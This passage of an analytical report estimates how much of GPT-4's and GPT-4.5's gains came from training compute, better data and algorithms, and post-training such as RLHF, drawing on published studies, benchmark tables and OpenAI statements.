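The uncertainty about GPT-4's compute widens the range further. At a threefold yearly gain, compute's share falls to 54% if GPT-4 used 20 times GPT-3's compute and rises to 68% if it used 200 times. At a sixfold gain, the share ranges from 42% to 56%.

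The comparison at equal compute is a partial check. A recipe advantage of four to five times puts compute's share at around 74%, and an advantage of 20 times puts it at 59%, so a reasonable estimate of compute's share is half to three-quarters. The 980-fold gain in the last row of the table looks unlikely, because it would mean that GPT-4's recipe could match GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far less than the 8.4 × 10²² that Llama 2 7B used to score two points above GPT-3 on MMLU.

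These percentages are shares of effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Exam points don't rise in proportion to effective compute, so the figures don't mean that 63% of GPT-4's extra points came from compute. They also rest on the assumption that OpenAI improved at the industry's average pace, and a single company could easily have been well ahead of or behind that pace over 2.3 years.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues reported a larger share for scale when they divided up improvements in next-word prediction directly. They used Shapley values, which average each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be added. On this measure, compute scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the gains across the pairs of models they compared. From an early 2018 Transformer to GPT-3, larger models and more data accounted for 93% of the gain and better efficiency for 7%. This fits OpenAI's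 description of GPT-3 as a fairly simple scale-up, but it is weak evidence about the step to GPT-4, for which OpenAI rebuilt its training system.

### Do better recipes help more at larger scale?

The decomposition treats the gain from better data and methods as a fixed multiplier, the same for small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They set out to explain a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, a figure that comes from extending the 2024 trend over the whole period.

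The experiments started with a small modern Transformer and swapped out one improvement at a time, such as its optimizer or its normalization (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range). Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM (an older design that processes text one token at a time), multiply to 21.7 times. The actual combined gain was only 7.9 times because the improvements partly overlapped. With estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total at small scale was about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

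The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, gives an advantage of several hundredfold. Almost none of the other architectural changes showed such growth. The exception was DeepMind's correction of the 2020 scaling advice, which helps more as runs grow because the old advice becomes more wasteful.

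| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer that follows the 2020 scaling advice | 352× |
| Switch to DeepMind's 2022 advice | 3.7× |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

This total works out to a factor of about 2.1 per year. It falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which Gundlach and colleagues think could come from data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their extrapolation. Extrapolation error is a serious possibility because their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and they extended the trend over many orders of magnitude of compute. They also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap with Transformers.

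GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so on this account the largest source of historical efficiency gains was complete before 2020, and only the last two factors remain for GPT-4. If GPT-3 had none of those improvements and GPT-4 had all of them, the efficiency gain was at most about 3.7 × 2.6, or 9.6 times, before counting better data. Compute's share would then be 65% with no gain from data, and 56% with a threefold gain, the most these researchers consider plausible from published comparisons. Switching to DeepMind's advice would have helped more at GPT-4's scale than at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would lower both shares slightly.

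The 2024 study, by contrast, attributes a gain of only 7.2 times to the Transformer, about a fifth of all algorithmic progress, and found no sign that progress slowed after 2018. If that is correct, the historical rate is a fair guide to 2020 to 2022, but if Gundlach and colleagues are correct, the rate partly reflects the earlier switch to the Transformer, whose benefits kept growing because compute budgets did. The two accounts give similar shares for GPT-4, 63% and about 56% to 65%, but only the second implies that measured algorithmic progress would slow down when compute stops growing.

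The gain is also hard to divide between compute and methods because some methods help more at larger scale. DeepMind's advice on how to split compute between model size and training data would have helped a small run in 2020 only a little, but a run the size of GPT-4 a lot. Part of the gain therefore required both the new method and more compute, and crediting it to one or the other is a matter of convention.

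### Better data or better algorithms?

So far, "recipe" has meant both training data and training methods. How much each contributed is even less certain, but several recent analyses argue that data contributed more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) compared changes in models from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, including new optimizers and activation functions, with changes in public training data from 2019 to 2025. The earliest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages popular on Reddit. The newest draw on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by programs that predict which pages will improve a model.

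Most of the gain came from the data, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. The newer datasets are also far larger, so part of the apparent gain from better data comes from having more data, which a developer can use only with a bigger compute budget.

Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) takes a similar view. In his view, labs mostly scaled up models and data from 2022 to 2024, and larger changes in architecture and optimizers gained ground only afterwards. Epoch AI also considers it possible that most software progress comes from better data, and suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for it.

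Controlled comparisons suggest more modest gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large 2024 study of web datasets in which the researchers claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for their new dataset, but most of the older datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Gundlach and colleagues ran no data experiments of their own, partly because losses on different datasets aren't comparable.

The strongest evidence that better data contributed to GPT-4's gains comes from its coding and mathematics scores. OpenAI added code and practice problems to the training data, and scores rose sharply on those tasks. But GPT-4 also improved on science questions and legal exams, where no one has identified a comparable change in the data, so targeted additions can't explain the whole jump.

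### Aschenbrenner's accounting

The best-known attempt to add up these gains is *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He measures progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. Using Epoch AI's estimates, he puts the growth in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude. He puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at 1 to 2 orders for the whole period from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Because he regards GPT-3 as a simple scale-up, nearly all of that gain would fall between GPT-3 and GPT-4. These ranges put training compute's share of the growth in effective compute between 43% and 67%.

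A third category, which he calls "unhobbling", covers human feedback, step-by-step prompting and tools. He thinks these gains are roughly as large as the other two but leaves them out of the sum because they are hard to convert into compute.

Aschenbrenner also suggests, based on OpenAI's prices, that about half of the growth in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 came from algorithms. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens at release, and GPT-4 cost $30 for input and $60 for output. The cost of running a model depends mostly on its parameter count, which grows with the square root of training compute under DeepMind's 2022 advice. A model with 100 times the effective compute should then have ten times the parameters and cost ten times as much to run. If the price stayed the same, better algorithms must have cut the running cost tenfold, which is half of the hundredfold increase on a logarithmic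 scale.

The calculation depends on GPT-3 having followed DeepMind's advice on model size, which it did not. Under that advice, the best size for GPT-3's compute was about 50 billion parameters, not 175 billion. A model trained with GPT-4's compute would have about 400 billion, which is eight times that optimum but only a little over twice GPT-3's actual size. The price may have stayed flat largely because GPT-3 was unusually large for its compute. Correcting that is a real efficiency gain, but Aschenbrenner himself estimates it at only somewhat more than threefold at GPT-3's scale.

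Prices are also an unreliable guide to costs. OpenAI had few competitors in 2020 and could charge what it liked, and by 2023 it could run its models on faster chips. The price study mentioned above tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models, to control for competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It still found a gain of about threefold a year.

The "half" estimate doesn't match Aschenbrenner's own trend either. He assumes that efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, or 14 times over 2.3 years. Compute grew 70 times, so algorithms would have to contribute another factor of 70 to account for half of the growth, which is five times what he assumes. In a footnote, he calls the price calculation "very naive" and says it is wrong in various ways, so his range of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude is the better summary of his view. The lower half of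 that range agrees well with the other estimates.

A deeper objection to the claim that models "predictably, reliably" improve with each order of magnitude of effective compute is that the trend in effective compute will track the trend in performance almost by definition. Researchers measure efficiency gains by how much models improve at a given training budget, so any unexplained improvement counts as more effective compute. Training compute doesn't have this problem, because anyone with the right records could measure it without test scores.

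The distinction between compute and methods matters most when Aschenbrenner extends the trend. He expects effective compute to grow about 100,000 times in the four years after GPT-4, and his best guess is that about two of those five orders of magnitude will come from algorithmic efficiency. That part of the forecast depends on improvements that researchers had not yet made when he wrote.

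## How much of the gain came from post-training?

The GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, while the GPT-4 released in March 2023 had gone through months of post-training. Estimates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency mostly leave that stage out. Some of the jump credited to a larger pretraining run could therefore have come from post-training. OpenAI measured the effect of post-training on GPT-4, but only on some of the exams it gave the model.

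### The base model sat the same exams

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice questions from 28 tests to the GPT-4 base model and to the same model after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter what the base model can do.

Scores on individual tests changed much more than the average did. The RLHF model did better on 13 tests and worse on 15. Its largest gains were on AP Chemistry (58.3% to 71.7%), the AMC 12 mathematics contest (20% to 32%), and the first round of the US chemistry olympiad (51.7% to 63.3%). Its largest loss was on AP Microeconomics (90.0% to 76.7%). But that test has only 30 questions, so the score fell from 27 right answers to 23, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much.

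If every question counts equally instead of every test, the RLHF model got about eight fewer right than the base model out of roughly 3,300. The margin of error on that many questions is about two percentage points, so RLHF probably raised or lowered the overall score by less than that.

OpenAI's other results allow a comparison with GPT-3.5, which is more useful. The GPT-3.5 in this table is a ChatGPT model that had already had its own post-training. The GRE figures come from reversing OpenAI's conversion formula, in which a score is 130 plus 40 times the share of right answers.

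| Test (text only) | Questions | GPT-3.5, post-trained | GPT-4, base | GPT-4, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 1,080 | 53% | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Advanced Sommelier (wine theory) | 385 | 46% | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| Certified Sommelier | 298 | 58% | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| GRE Verbal | 40 | 60% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 42.5% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Chemistry olympiad, first round | 60 | 40% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
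| AMC 12 | 25 | 20% | 20% | 32% |

On the medicine and wine tests, nearly all of the improvement over GPT-3.5 was already there before RLHF. On the tests in the last three rows, between 40% and 100% of the gain came after RLHF, which might mean that RLHF helped with calculation. But those three tests have only 125 questions between them, and the pattern isn't consistent, since the RLHF model did worse than the base model on SAT Math (86.2% against 91.4%) and AP Calculus (57.8% against 66.7%).

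RLHF contributed nothing to GPT-4's scores on the seven standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and GSM-8K, because OpenAI tested the base model on them. Outsiders measured their forecasts against one of those scores, the 86.4% on MMLU.

### What OpenAI's comparison leaves out

Each multiple-choice prompt gave several solved questions with written explanations before the unsolved one. This format is close to ideal for a base model, which continues text. Post-training should matter most when a person types a question without examples, but OpenAI published no exam scores for the base model under those conditions.

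OpenAI also published no base-model scores for written answers. It considered the two models hard to compare fairly there because its method of collecting written answers probably favors a model that follows instructions. The missing scores include those for the essays and practical tasks that make up half of the bar exam, and the bar exam isn't among the 28 tests. The base model may know as much law as the released one, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have written passing essays.

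### What RLHF did change

The clearest improvement was on TruthfulQA, a test that pairs questions with wrong answers that sound right. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and a model that has learned the proverb tends to pick "no". The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF model was much better. OpenAI tested the base model with and without solved examples, so the prompt format doesn't seem to explain the difference. However, OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so the size of the gain is less certain.

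RLHF also made the model's calibration worse. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The base model was highly calibrated on a sample of MMLU questions, and the post-trained model was much less so.

Refusals changed because OpenAI trained for them directly. A GPT-4 classifier took a request, the model's answer and a written rubric, and sorted the answer into categories such as "refusal in the desired style". OpenAI used the result as part of the reward during RLHF. The released GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. The training also reduced refusals of acceptable requests. An early GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, but a later one suggested some shops after advising against smoking.

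Raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts from real users, but GPT-4 had both a stronger base model and newer post-training, so this figure doesn't show how much each contributed. InstructGPT gives a cleaner measurement of post-training's effect because OpenAI kept the pretraining the same.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each prompt in a larger set, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 further, so that it wrote answers the reward model scored highly.

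Post-training InstructGPT took little data and compute. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt that showed it how to follow instructions. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the models had not just learned their trainers' tastes. On tasks such as summarizing, where every fact should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

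Most test scores, by contrast, at best stayed about the same after post-training. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the first version of the method made the models worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including DROP, HellaSwag and a French-to-English translation test, a loss OpenAI called an "alignment tax". Mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning removed most of the loss and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but the model still lagged on DROP and translation.

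One reason for the contrast is that customers mostly used the model for tasks unlike the benchmarks. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their prompts, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model can become far more useful for writing and brainstorming while its benchmark scores stay flat.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5

InstructGPT and GPT-3 share a base model, but the GPT-3.5 models come from a newer one that OpenAI trained on text and code. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 only on demonstrations, then added reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003. It says it fine-tuned ChatGPT, which came next, from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. The change of base model was easy to miss because, as AIwire (2022) noted, OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT appeared.

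The 26-point rise on MMLU between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could have come from a new pretraining run, post-training, or both. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that separates them, and it doesn't specify which GPT-3.5 model it used in its benchmark table. The InstructGPT results suggest that most of the rise came from pretraining, because the same kind of post-training did little for GPT-3's scores on other academic tests.

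The new pretraining run was probably larger too. OpenAI has never disclosed the run's compute, but a common outside estimate is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times GPT-3's and a tenth of GPT-4's.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Post-training gains and pretraining gains are hard to compare because they often show up on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed expressing both in terms of training compute. They ask how much more compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement from a larger training run.

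Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% on a test, and fine-tuning raises it to 55%. Suppose also that a model without the fine-tuning would need compute C′ to reach 55%. Then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If C′ is five times C, the fine-tuning has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

Most of the published values are lower bounds, because there is usually no unimproved model that performs exactly as well as the improved one. If a small model with an improvement beats a model trained without it on 26 times as much compute, the gain is equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other papers and did not run their own experiments.

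They call all such improvements "post-training enhancements", a broader category than post-training as this report uses the term. It includes prompts and programs that call the model many times, neither of which changes the model's parameters.

| Enhancement | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE | more than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
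| Solved examples in the prompt | Everyday physics questions | about 2 | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step prompting | GSM-8K | about 9 | up to 10 times |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | GSM-8K | more than 26 | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, math, dates | more than 20 | unchanged |
| InstructGPT's post-training | Following instructions | more than 3,900 | unchanged |
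| InstructGPT's post-training | Many public benchmarks | none | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and the one-off training usually cost less than 1% as much as pretraining.

The 3,900-fold figure is the most striking number here and one of the least reliable. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training on demonstrations improved human preference ratings by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have, and that reinforcement learning then added more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Multiplying the two gives 3,900, but the largest GPT-3 in the comparison was about 135 times the size of the smallest, so the product is far outside the tested range. The estimate is also based on human preference, which is what the training optimized, and Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic.

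A high value can also mean that extra compute doesn't help on a given test, as is probably the case for TruthfulQA. Davidson and colleagues credit InstructGPT with a gain of more than 130 on that test because the 1.3-billion-parameter version beat the full GPT-3. But the InstructGPT paper reports that this small version did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a plain GPT-3 of the same size. If both claims refer to the same scores, the small plain GPT-3 also beat the large one, so post-training doesn't explain the small model's advantage.

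Other weaknesses also bias the estimates upward. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method looks best. The estimate for step-by-step prompting uses the largest PaLM model as its comparison, and that model had too little training data for its size, which makes scaling up look worse than it should. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated this estimate with newer models. They also expect that combining several enhancements gives less than the product of the separate gains.

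By the same measure, the gain from GPT-4's RLHF on multiple-choice exams was very small. The Llama models gained between 14 and 24 points on MMLU for each tenfold increase in compute. If exam scores respond similarly, the 0.3-point gain from RLHF is equivalent to 3% to 5% more compute, and even the two-point margin of error is equivalent to at most about 40% more.

How the model is used matters more in comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI lists step-by-step prompting for GPT-4 on GSM-8K but not for GPT-3.5. If that prompting helped as much as a ninefold increase in compute, the gain would be nearly as large as that from the estimated tenfold difference in compute between the two models, so the prompt might account for a good part of the 35-point rise. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 running inside a program called LATS beat GPT-4 with basic prompting. LATS has the model write several solutions,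 test them, reflect on the failures and continue searching from the best attempts, which took about 80 times as much computation per problem.

### Improving GPT-4 without a larger run

The same techniques work on GPT-4. One of them, Reflexion, shows the model its last attempt and the result, asks how it could have done better, and adds its reflection to the next prompt. Davidson and colleagues report that this significantly improved GPT-4's results on programming, reasoning and multi-step text tasks. Other researchers connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware and built a system that planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals. A language model without such hardware can't do that at any size, so a compute-equivalent gain would be meaningless in this case.

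A fine-tuned version of GPT-4 also held the MATH record in mid-2023. All of these gains built on the original pretraining run, and none of them would appear in a forecast of GPT-4's loss.

Later models released under the GPT-4 name are weaker evidence. The original GPT-4 was trained mostly on text from before September 2021, while the newer version in the Polish medical study was trained on text up to December 2023. To add two years of text, OpenAI must have done more than repeat the post-training. Any improvement in such a version could come from new data, further pretraining or better post-training, and OpenAI has not published enough to separate these causes.

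### New ability, or easier access to old ability?

In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI suggested that RLHF "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It argued that RLHF used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. In a reply to rpglover64's LessWrong question *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* (2023), one commenter similarly argued that base GPT-3 can already follow instructions if the prompt sets the task up well.

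This is supported by an example in which OpenAI asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. More than 96% of the post-training data was English, so InstructGPT can't have learned its French there. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the point, but the exam scores of GPT-4's base and RLHF versions, a much larger sample, fit the same explanation.

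Post-training's small compute budget doesn't rule out a large gain in ability, though. The practice problems that OpenAI mixed into GPT-4's pretraining were also a tiny fraction of the data, and they may have raised its GSM-8K score considerably. Minerva is a stronger example. Google trained PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical writing, using about 10% as much compute as pretraining, and the 8-billion-parameter Minerva then beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH. Prompting could hardly have improved the small model that much. Post-training on new material can evidently add ability, while training on human preferences mostly changes which of its abilities a model uses.

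TruthfulQA falls between the two. GPT-4's base model often chose the popular falsehood even with examples to guide it, so a user could not have got the better answers just by writing a better prompt. But the base model may still have contained the correct information, since the probabilities it gave its MMLU answers closely matched its accuracy. Whether the improvement after post-training counts as a new ability depends on whether "ability" means what a model can do with the best possible prompt or what it does when someone asks.

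The choice of definition hardly matters for the MMLU and HumanEval scores, because OpenAI measured them before RLHF. It matters a great deal for the impression GPT-4 made on people who had last tried the GPT-3 of 2020. That model might respond to a question with more questions, while GPT-4 had been trained to answer. Even a forecaster who had predicted GPT-4's loss perfectly could not have worked out from the loss how much of that difference people would notice.

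## Did larger pretraining runs after GPT-4 repeat the result?

A forecast that worked once may have worked partly by luck, and the obvious check is a later run with much more compute. The closest case is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an essay on GPT-4.5, every model OpenAI released in the previous two years was smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI disclosed even less about GPT-4.5 than about GPT-4, so the check is rough.

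### How large was GPT-4.5?

OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model but declined to give its size or training compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts guessed it might have 4 or 5 trillion parameters. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, the cheaper 2024 successor to GPT-4.

People usually say that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, but OpenAI's statements behind this figure are ambiguous. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", which could refer to compute or to effective compute. OpenAI later removed this phrase and a statement that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", as The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* noted. Mark Chen, OpenAI's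 chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the model sits at the "next order of magnitude" and attributed its name to a tenfold improvement in compute and efficiency. If the tenfold figure includes efficiency, training compute alone increased by less.

If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 implies a total of about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even a model exactly on trend should then have improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 did over GPT-3, because GPT-4 used about 70 times GPT-3's compute. Under DeepMind's 2022 formula, a run ten times larger than GPT-4's lowers the loss by only about a quarter as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 did. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is a fairer comparison for GPT-4.5, because outsiders estimate that it also took about ten times more compute.

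GPT-4.5 did not isolate the effect of size either. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credits more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations" and describes new post-training methods that use data derived from smaller models.

### What OpenAI reported about the trend

When Kantrowitz asked whether the returns to adding compute and data had started to tail off, Chen answered that OpenAI was "seeing the same returns". He said the company had projected GPT-4.5's performance from all its earlier models and that the result matched the projection. OpenAI published neither the projection nor the result, though for GPT-4 it had published a graph that outsiders could examine.

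A few weeks later, Altman discussed the run on video with three people who had worked on it. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes with quotations, covers most of the discussion, though its wording may be slightly off. The project took about two years and almost all of OpenAI's effort. The team spent the first year on large trial runs and scaling studies, which checked that an improvement seen in small models would persist in bigger ones. One participant said that scaling laws "keep going and probably keep going for a long time".

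Other remarks make the run look less like a clean confirmation. The team was surprised by how differently parts of its work scaled, and it made changes during the run, some of which helped more than expected. A loss forecast assumes a fixed recipe, so a run whose recipe improved partway through could match the forecast for reasons unrelated to the scaling law. OpenAI hasn't said how large these improvements were.

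The participants described a run's test loss as predictable, and the link from lower loss to greater intelligence as something close to magic. They still considered OpenAI's private code the best text for measuring loss, as the company had for GPT-4. They also said that compute had limited what OpenAI could train up to GPT-4, but that for GPT-4.5 some kinds of data were the limit. Forecasts made with DeepMind's formula assume that the supply of text will keep growing with compute, so they will be too optimistic about the next run if good text runs short.

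### Scores

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained with extra reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer, whereas GPT-4.5 answers immediately.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
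| AIME 2024 (a school mathematics contest) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (a multilingual MMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, most clearly on factual knowledge, which fits the idea that a larger pretraining run mainly adds knowledge. But o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and on SWE-bench Verified, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much.

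The announcement includes no scores for the original GPT-4, so the comparison that matters most for scaling has to come from other sources. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a "time horizon", the length of programming task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. Except for GPT-4.5, the time horizons below are METR's 2025 estimates as given in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*.

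| Model | Epoch's index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | – | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.2 | about 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index, and GPT-4 scored 7 points higher than GPT-3.5. METR's time horizon for GPT-4.5 was six times as long as for GPT-4, and its time horizon for GPT-4 was eight times as long as for GPT-3.5. By these measures the two steps were roughly the same size, as Chen claimed for traditional benchmarks in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. Neither measure is precise. Epoch's intervals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are each about 18 points wide, and METR had only seven days to test an early version of GPT-4.5, which it ran in a program designed for a different model.

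GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a gain that some defenders of pretraining cite but that is poor evidence for scale. Obsolete reports that GPT-4 Turbo, a late-2023 update of GPT-4, solved 2.8% of SWE-bench Verified, so GPT-4.5's 38% is more than a tenfold gain. But models attempt this test inside a program, or scaffold, that finds the relevant files and applies the model's edits, and better scaffolds raise the scores of the same model. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported 33.2% for GPT-4o with the best public scaffold, so a model that was probably much smaller than GPT-4.5 had already achieved nearly all of the gain.

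### The reception

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, The Information reported that Altman had called it a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks". Many early users found that it did worse than reasoning models at mathematics, coding and logic. The Decoder noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much smaller model from Anthropic, did better in many areas. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API.

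In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than an even earlier Claude and saw this as "a big disaster". OpenAI has not confirmed this. In the video, however, OpenAI's team recalled that people liked the model much more than expected.

In OpenAI's tests, people preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type. Chen's figures were a little higher, at 60% for everyday use and almost 70% for professional work. Raters had preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70% of prompts. GPT-4.5 was therefore a smaller step than GPT-4 over the best model users already had. The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4.5, because GPT-4o had two more years of improvements than GPT-3.5.

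Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that GPT-4.5 was about 20% better at extracting the right information from very large datasets. He thought a bank or a law firm would happily pay five or ten times more for that. He described himself as "in the camp of not diminishing returns yet".

### Were the gains as large as they should have been?

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tries to settle this by comparing GPT-4.5 with a trend from Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Their recipes were presumably similar, so differences in their scores should mostly reflect compute. The essay fits a curve to each benchmark, uses it to predict the score at ten times GPT-4's compute, and finds that GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. On this reading,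 GPT-4.5 disappointed people only because GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the first reasoning models had come out in between and made its improvement over GPT-4 much less surprising.

The method has some weaknesses. It assumes the tenfold figure, and it extends the curve to seven times the compute of its last point, the largest Llama, which used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A commenter on the essay also pointed out that post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on particular benchmarks, which is hard to allow for without access to the base models.

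Llama 3.1 405B used about 50 times as much training compute as Llama 3.1 8B and scored 12 points higher on Epoch's index, or about 7 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Assumption about GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | Growth in effective compute | Expected gain on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, same recipe | 10× | 7 points |
| Ten times the compute, and a recipe improving threefold a year for two years | 90× | 14 points |
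| Actual gain | | 11 points |

GPT-4.5 did better than compute alone would predict, but somewhat worse than compute and better training recipes together would. The margins of error are wide enough for either forecast to be right. Whether the result is "on trend" or "below trend" depends on what the trend includes.

Returns from larger runs could have fallen even if the loss matched its forecast, because a model can keep getting better at predicting text while the extra predictions become less useful. If GPT-4 had already learned from most good books and reference works, a tenfold larger run would have to draw more of its text from ordinary web pages, and learning to predict those slightly better might not make the model better at writing software. This is plausible, and OpenAI's remark that it had become short of some data supports it, but nobody outside the company can measure how much this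 effect mattered.

OpenAI dropped its most expensive model instead of giving it the reasoning training that had worked so well on smaller ones. This is also evidence that the model was not an excellent foundation. But cost may explain the decision even if scaling did not fail, since reasoning models write very long answers and each word from a huge model is expensive.

The clearest result is that others caught up using far less compute. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute and a sixtieth of GPT-4.5's. Its March 2025 version scored 136.5 on Epoch's index, less than a point below GPT-4.5. This is little evidence about whether scaling works, because a larger run with DeepSeek's recipe would presumably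 have done better. It does show that by 2025, two years of improvements in data and methods were worth more than a tenfold increase in compute.

Some of the gains credited to smaller models may have depended on large training runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* suggests that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled, meaning that their developers trained them partly on the output of larger models.

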